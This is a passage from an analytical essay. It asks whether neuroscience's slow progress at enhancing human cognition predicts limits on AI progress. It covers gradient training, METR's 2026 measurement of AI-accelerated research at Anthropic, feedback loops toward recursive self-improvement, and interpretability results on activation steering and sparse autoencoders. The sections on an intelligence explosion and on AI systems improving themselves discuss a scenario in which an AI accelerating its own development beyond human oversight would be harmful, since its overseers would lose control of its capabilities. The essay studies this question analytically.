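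AI Impacts objects that the essay does not measure how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Without those measurements, slow progress does not show that researchers will miss a particular date.

### Kurzweil's reply and others

Replying to Allen in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as its trillions of connections suggest, because its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which are relevant to the brain.

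This is a weak argument that brains will be easy to understand, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to explain. A basic program for training a language model, for example, can be a few hundred lines long, excluding standard software libraries, while the trained network's weights may fill many gigabytes. Reading the program does not show how the network solves a problem. But the example does support Kurzweil's view that people can build such a system, since engineers can write a short recipe and let training produce the weights.

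Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems, including brains, without understanding them. The untrained fly simulation gives this some support, although its builders had to adjust one class of synapse by hand, which reflects the kind of missing knowledge Allen and Greaves had in mind. A commenter in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* objected that Allen was wrong to treat copying human intelligence as a precondition for the singularity.

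Later events have settled some of these disagreements:

| Claim by Allen and Greaves | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the brain will advance slowly and irregularly | right so far |
| Copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, as well as a scan | supported by work on the roundworm, and mostly by work on the fly |
| Highly capable software has to wait for a deep understanding of cognition | wrong |
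| AI research is unlikely to speed up | wrong |
| The singularity will not arrive by 2045 | still open |

Modern AI was built from scratch, using training instead of a theory of thought. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published new mathematical results from one of its models, with formal versions of many of the proofs. Nobody had first worked out how human mathematicians think. Allen and Greaves doubted that software would start a singularity because they thought advanced abilities need prior understanding. They were mistaken about that, even though the singularity has not happened.

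### Access, copies and quick tests

Engineers can do things to a network that no neuroscientist can do to a living person's brain:

| | Living human brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the connections | impossible in detail | every weight, exactly |
| Changing them | drugs, currents and practice, each affecting many at once | any weight, to any value |
| Copying the system | impossible | exact copies, limited only by storage |
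| Testing a change | weeks to years | often minutes; weeks or months if it needs a large new training run |
| Undoing it | often impossible | reload the saved file |
| Permission | ethics review and willing volunteers | no ethics board for most tests |

Exact copies make small improvements much easier to detect. Suppose a network answers 7,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, and an engineer alters a copy of it. The altered copy correctly answers 300 questions that the original got wrong but misses 200 that the original got right, for a net gain of 100 questions, or 1 percentage point. If the change had no real effect on accuracy, the numbers of gains and losses among those 500 questions would typically differ by about √500, or 22, so a difference of 100 is very unlikely to be luck.

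If the two copies had answered different sets of 10,000 questions, their scores would typically have differed by about 65 by chance alone, so a gain of 100 would be weak evidence of improvement. Gains are even harder to detect in trials that compare separate groups of people, because the volunteers differ as well.

Unlike a person, a saved copy of a neural network doesn't get better at a test by taking it, and a placebo can't affect its score. A comparable problem is that test questions may have leaked into its training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory.

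Quick tests are less useful for ideas that require training a new network. A change that helps a small network may not help a large one, and some methods may work only at a large scale. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises this as a possible limit on how fast AI research could go without ever larger training runs. A laboratory may be able to test thousands of small edits in a day but complete only a few full-sized training runs in a year.

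### Finding a better weight without an explanation

Training calculates a useful direction of change for every weight in a neural network at once, so engineers don't have to guess which of billions of weights to change. If they did, access to the weights alone would not help much.

A single weight shows how this works. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight w, the input is 3, and the correct output is 9. With w at 2 the output is 6, so the squared error is (6 − 9)², or 9. The slope of the error, which measures how fast it changes as w increases, is

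2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18

The slope is negative, so increasing w reduces the error. The training procedure moves the weight a small step in that direction:

new w = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18

The output is now 6.54 and the squared error has fallen to about 6.05. In a large network, a method called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in one pass, and training repeats the step many thousands of times.

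An engineer can calculate which way to change every weight in a neural network to improve the network's performance, even without knowing what any of the weights does. Researchers have no comparable method for a living brain, because they cannot measure which way each synapse should change.

Researchers often cannot explain how a trained network works, but they can find changes that improve it as long as they can score its performance. This weakens the claim that AI researchers face the same gap between knowledge and improvement as neuroscientists. The gap remains for goals that are hard to score, such as good judgement about which research question to pursue.

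### What networks have in common with brains

A neural network is much like a brain in how hard it is to explain. A large network has billions of weights or more, and an optimiser adjusts each one to reduce the network's error. Engineers have documents describing the network's size, layers and training, but none listing which weights do arithmetic.

Networks also store concepts in overlapping patterns, so a single unit rarely has a single meaning. Suppose a network uses two units to represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart on a plane, with the first concept along the first unit's axis. The overlap lets the network represent more concepts than it has units, and it does little harm if only one of the concepts is usually present at a time. But someone who raises the first unit's activity by 1 to strengthen the first concept by 1 will also weaken the other two by 0.5 each, because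 the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

A neural network is easier to inspect than a brain, but the results may be no easier to interpret. Jonas and Kording could record and disable every transistor in a chip, yet standard neuroscience methods still failed to explain how it worked.

How far neuroscience's record on enhancement applies to neural networks therefore depends on why it produced so little. If the main cause was missing theory, much of the difficulty carries over to networks. If it was coarse tools, the difficulty doesn't carry over, because an engineer can change any weight. If it was slow experiments, the difficulty carries over only to changes that need large training runs. The record in people doesn't show which cause mattered most, so it can't establish that the main one was the gap between knowing the parts and knowing what to change. At most, it gives a reason to expect difficulty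 when researchers have to rely on explanation alone.

### Has training already taken the easy gains?

Training may already have made the simple improvements to a network, as natural selection may have done for the brain. Near the end of training, the average slope for most weights is close to zero, so small changes to them barely affect the training score. Larger random changes usually make it worse. Multiplying every weight in one layer by 1.1 is roughly like taking a drug, and there is little reason to expect it to help.

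A version of Algernon's law therefore probably holds for trained networks. If a simple change to the weights greatly improved the score that training optimizes, training would probably have made it already. But the rule has large exceptions.

Developers usually stop training a neural network because of the cost, even though more training would still lower its error. The score used in training also differs from what users want. Bostrom and Sandberg make a similar point about humans, that evolution selected for reproduction while people may have other goals. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and a model that does this well may still be poor at following a long plan. Developers then train it further on tasks with answers they can score, a method called reinforcement learning.

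The most important exception is that training adjusts only the weights. Engineers choose the network's size, training data, pattern of connections and training method. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, dates only from 2017, so engineers have had far less time than evolution, and it would be surprising if they had already found the best version. A brain also has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, whereas a company can build a larger network by buying more chips.

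Some evidence suggests that easy gains remained in these choices. Davidson argues that AI progress has accelerated recently partly because it became easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. This does not show how many easy gains are left.

### Faster progress without an explanation

AI systems have become more capable mainly through more data, more computing power, better training methods and, recently, research by AI systems themselves. None of these requires knowing which weights hold a particular skill.

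METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a measurement from inside a leading AI company, the developer of the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including the performance of unreleased models.

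METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the models' scores on an index that combines many tests had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

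METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

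Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which make each unit of compute go further. If s is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, and those methods now improve m times as fast while compute grows at its old rate, the overall pace is

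s × m + (1 − s)

For the pace to double, m must be 3 if s is a half, or 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, improving methods 3 times as fast takes 3², or 9, times as much labour. Cotra also allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates that it takes about 10 times as much, though this figure is very uncertain.

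Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress doubles if labour and research compute both double, but rises by only 46% if labour alone doubles. Tadepalli estimates that less than half of the acceleration is due to AI. The objection is reasonable, because METR's confident finding was about compute used for training, not for experiments. But extra compute also lets researchers try more ideas and keep those that work. The redacted evidence may include some benefit from studying networks' internals, though neither explanation depends on it.

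OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published two weeks after METR's study, gives a similar picture of another company. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing code and running experiments. The Rundown AI lists the main results:

| Tasks OpenAI researchers gave to agents | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
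| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

Researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. In interviews, they said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had stated that people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

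The METR figures come from well-defined tasks and, as with gains from brain training, faster progress on those tasks may not carry over to others, such as research with vaguer goals. Checking results can also become a bottleneck. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had undermined an argument that other work depended on. A proof checker can catch such errors, but testing a proposed improvement to a large network may require an expensive training run.

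### Feedback without self-knowledge

An intelligence explosion would require a feedback loop, which Davidson divides into stages. More capable AI does more research, which increases the total research effort, and the added effort produces more capable AI. An AI system could contribute at every stage by writing code and running experiments on other networks, without examining its own weights.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before it. Suppose each improvement leads to research that produces another improvement r times as large, starting with a gain of 10 units. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20. If r is 1.2, each gain is larger than the last until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits progress.

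Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The doubling had shown that a shortage of computing power for experiments does not stop progress immediately, but the shortage could still do so later. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more alarmed and emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

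The complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described may still apply to AI in a different form. Cotra accepts that each improvement in methods takes more work to find than the last, but this limits AI progress only if the difficulty grows faster than the supply of research labour. In neuroscience the labour came from people, whose number grows slowly. AI companies can increase the supply by running more copies of a model, and each better model adds to it further.

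Neuroscience's limited success in enhancing human cognition is relevant to a forecast in which an AI system reads its own weights, works out how it thinks and rewrites itself. It is much less relevant to a forecast in which AI systems run large numbers of experiments on new networks, because nobody has ever been able to do the equivalent with human brains.

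## What studying the insides of AI models has done for their abilities

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. It is the closest thing AI research has to neuroscience, but coarse tools and slow experiments should limit it much less. If it has still added little to networks' abilities, a lack of theory becomes a more likely reason that neuroscience has also done little to enhance human cognition. The comparison is imperfect because much interpretability research aims to make AI safer, and few experiments have tried to make a model more capable.

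### Finding a direction and pushing along it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that each layer of a transformer reads this list and adds to it, so the list works as a shared memory. Components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens. The numbers a model computes as it runs are called its activations.

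A feature is a property that people can recognise in those activations, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as directions, meaning particular combinations of many neurons' activity. The simplest way to find a direction has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of examples, such as questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong.
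2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at one place.
3. Average the activations for each set.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

Steering means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model produces an answer. The weights stay the same. One common version is

new activations = a + α × σ × θ

where a is the original activations and θ is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. The quantity σ is how much activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the strength of the push.

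Suppose the chosen place has only two numbers. They average (4, 3) for correct answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so θ is (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 2 and the researcher sets α to 1.5, steering adds (1.8, 2.4). Activations that started at the average for wrong answers move to (2.8, 1.4), more than halfway to the average for correct ones.

This method works only for a property the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for features without being told what they are. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of possible features, using only a few at a time. Its training minimises

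error in the rebuilt activations + λ × number of active features

where λ sets the penalty for using more features. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as baseball, though someone still has to work out what that thing is. To steer with a feature, researchers set it to a high value and convert the list back into activations.

### Eight attention heads and the word "To"

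In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) used the subtraction method to raise three open models' mathematics scores. They asked each model for only the answer to each problem, then compared its activations just before correct answers with those just before incorrect ones. This gave them a direction for every attention head.

Steering the heads whose activations best predicted a correct answer cut one model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from just over 40% to 24%. Activations can predict whether an answer will be right without having any useful effect on it.

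The researchers therefore chose heads by their effect on the first word of the answer. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", while wrong ones often began with a dollar sign. For each head, the researchers calculated how strongly a push would favour the openings typical of correct answers, and they steered the eight best heads.

One problem involved 30 sheep, half of which gave 1 kilogram of milk a day and half 2 kilograms. The model answered 15 kilograms without steering. When steered, it began its answer with "To", calculated 15 and 30 kilograms for the two halves, and added them to get 45.

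The table gives some of the results. GSM8K contains school math word problems, SVAMP contains simpler ones, and GSM-Plus contains altered GSM8K problems that the researchers did not use to choose the heads.

| Model and test | Answer only | Answer only, steered | Prompt to work step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
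| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7% | 79.3% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus | 65.6% | 80.4% | 84.1% |

The three gains on GSM8K average 23 points, although the paper's abstract gives the average as 16. The direction matters, since reversing it lowered Llama's GSM8K score to 47%, well below its unsteered score. Steering a single head produced more than half of the gain from steering all eight.

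The gains carried over to other mathematics problems, though not equally. On HARP, a harder set of competition problems, Qwen3's score rose from 35.4% to 49.1%, but Llama's rose only from 21.5% to 22.7%. Every test had short numerical or algebraic answers, so this is near transfer.

The gains look more impressive than they are because the baseline prompt asked for the answer alone, which discouraged the models from writing out their working. Steering mostly got them to show some working again. A plain request to work step by step usually did at least as well, though steered answers were 20 to 70% shorter. A prompt that asked for brief working might have shortened answers as much.

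When Dutta and colleagues compared layers, they also used a very strong push, about 16 standard deviations for Llama and 26 for Qwen3, which is far outside the range that the heads normally produce. This looks more like forcing the model to start an explanation than restoring a state in which it reasons well.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) found a similar effect in another model, Gemma-2-9B. Steering made the model begin its answers with "First", and it scored 58.7% on GSM8K, close to the result from a manual prompt. Steering with a single sparse-autoencoder feature usually worked better, but the best steering fell well short of a prompt with eight worked examples.

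### Borrowing another model's timing

A reasoning model is a language model given extra training in working through problems before it answers. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) examines what this training adds to the base model, which has only learned to predict text.

They first used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained a vector for each kind that pushes the base model towards that step.

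To solve a new problem, they ran both models together and had each predict the next token at every point. If the predictions matched, the system used that token. If they differed, the system used the reasoning model's activations to determine which category of step should come next, added that category's vector to the base model's activations, and had the base model produce the token.

The largest pair used Qwen2.5-32B as the base model, with a reasoning model that developers had made from it by reinforcement learning:

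| Test | Base model | Base model, steered | Reasoning model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| 1,000 other competition problems | 65.7% | 80.6% | 95.9% | 49% |

The system steered only about 12% of tokens. Steering towards a random category closed much less of the gap, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

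These are large gains, but they don't provide a way to build a better model. The system requires the finished reasoning model at every step, so it takes more compute to run than the reasoning model alone, and it scores lower. Like the hippocampal prosthesis, it has no obvious way to exceed the performance it copies. The vectors also came from training on the reasoning model's own text, so much of the gain came from further training.

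The experiment may be more useful as evidence about training. Steering closed an average of about 76% of the gap in the four pairs whose reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% in the five pairs whose reasoning model had learned wholly or partly by imitating worked solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while imitation changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that the difference may instead have arisen because their vectors suited the second group less well.

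If the conclusion is right, developers might find a cheaper way to teach the timing, but the experiment did not test that. All the scores were again for mathematics, partly because many of the categories involved numerical calculation.

### Steering against prompting and training

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering directly with its plain alternatives. The task was to make a model work a given concept into its answer, for example by bringing the Golden Gate Bridge into a reply about something else. They used 500 concepts for each of four places in two sizes of the model Gemma-2. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the researchers combined the three marks:

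score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any of the three marks is zero, the answer scores zero.

| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, training that adjusts activations | 0.741 |
| Training all the weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA, training a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned by training | 0.543 |
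| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Asking the model in writing worked best. The two best methods that act on activations, LoReFT and ReFT-r1, learned from examples of the desired answers, so they were a form of training.

The difference between averages was much better at detecting a concept than at producing it. Given one passage that contained the concept and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time, slightly more often than prompting did. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following the user's instructions.

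*AxBench* measures how well a method controls what a model writes. Making a model mention a bridge, for example, doesn't make it smarter, but raising its ability by steering requires the same kind of control, and sparse autoencoders provided little of it.

Part of the problem was poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags people had put on online forum posts and chose a separate strength for each feature. Sparse autoencoders then did almost as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompting. They suggest that prompting may have an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow written instructions. Such an advantage would make the comparison a less fair test of the features, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a better answer.

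In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion with a different task. They trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations. A classifier that used the raw activations was almost perfect, even on types of request it had not seen. One that used a single sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the raw-activation classifier on new types of request. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

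Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a classifier could have learned to detect the formatting instead of the harm. Finding such faults could improve a model's abilities, because a model trained on cleaner data may learn more of what its developers intended. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods.

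The DeepMind team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In an online discussion of the report, the researcher Sam Marks objected that some of the evidence counts against interpretability in general rather than sparse autoencoders in particular. If an ordinary method does a job well, there is less need to explain the model's internals. He also argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already, which would make the weak results so far a bad sign.

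Peng, Movva and colleagues take a more favourable view in *Position*, arguing that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, and that most of the negative results tested the second use. Such a discovery might show developers why a model fails at something, but they would still have to find a remedy.

### How much of a large model anyone understands

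Researchers have explained some small networks in detail, but even those explanations can need revision. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, a set with a rule for combining its members. One team worked out an algorithm that the networks seemed to use. A second team found that account incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

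The review reports that many behaviours of large models remain unexplained. Methods that need little computation give only a coarse picture, and more detailed ones are impractical for the most capable models. Training one type of sparse network to stand in for parts of a model with 9 billion weights can already take thousands of hours of processor time.

A stand-in may also reproduce a model's activations without computing them in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested for this kind of problem using artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. A low error therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study raised a similar concern about neuroscience.

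Two leading interpretability teams now put less effort into understanding models completely, although a complete account would be the most useful for redesigning them. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and towards specific problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. Both teams still work in the field, and Anthropic's changed its priorities mainly because safety work was urgently needed.

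Researchers also have limited knowledge of how networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that understanding "remains primitive" and that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access, but they are optimistic that a theory could explain the regular patterns they see.

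Some of that theory is already useful. Scaling laws are simple formulas that predict how a network's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow, and they help developers decide how to spend a training budget. Other work lets developers tune settings, such as the size of each training step, on a small network and reuse them on a large one. These results describe the training process as a whole, and developers can use them without knowing what any feature or circuit does.

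### Will interpretability speed up AI progress?

Some researchers worry that interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, will make the models more capable, because people who understood AI systems better could use that knowledge to improve them. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, warned that the field could become dangerous for this reason if it went well. On this view, the weak results so far are not very reassuring, because one important discovery could quickly be used in every new model.

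In a few early cases, researchers have used findings about the insides of AI models to try to improve them. In 2023, researchers at Meta and Inria noticed that image models were using uninformative patches of a picture as working memory. They gave the models some blank slots to use instead, which improved several results. Researchers designing H3, a 2022 language model, tested their ideas on small tasks based on induction heads, a pattern-copying circuit that interpretability researchers had described.

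The steering experiments also partly support this side. They show that a small change in the right place can shift a model's score by tens of points, and that researchers can find that place with few resources. Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory to guide the design of models and improve performance for the same computing power. That is a forecast, but scaling laws make it more believable.

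Researchers who expect interpretability to matter little for ability can cite direct comparisons with other methods. Prompting beat every other method in *AxBench*, and step-by-step prompts usually matched or beat steering in mathematics. In the experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, a model that developers had improved by ordinary training scored highest. Detailed methods also take more work on larger models, and new models keep appearing, so a model may be obsolete before researchers can explain it thoroughly.

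This evidence also has gaps. Nearly all the comparisons used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and the largest models may behave differently. *AxBench* and the DeepMind report did not measure ability. A company that found a large gain by studying its models' internals would have good reason to keep it secret, so published work may understate what the method can do. AI agents could also take over much of the labour, which would weaken the argument about cost.

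The published results favour the sceptics for now. The successful interventions mostly brought out abilities that a prompt or ordinary training could also bring out, and none clearly improved a model beyond what those methods achieve. Researchers also needed little understanding of why the interventions worked. Dutta and colleagues used averages and a scoring formula to find which attention heads mattered, and left explaining why they matter to future work.

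Researchers have better access to the insides of AI models than to those of brains, but reading a model's internals still does not reliably show them how to improve it. A direction in a model's activations that detects a concept 94% of the time can still be a poor way to make the model produce that concept, much as brain recordings can predict whether someone will remember a word without showing which pulses of stimulation would help. The worry that this research speeds up AI progress would be much stronger if an intervention based on a model's internals beat both the best available prompt and an equal amount of extra training, on tasks that researchers had not used to find the intervention.
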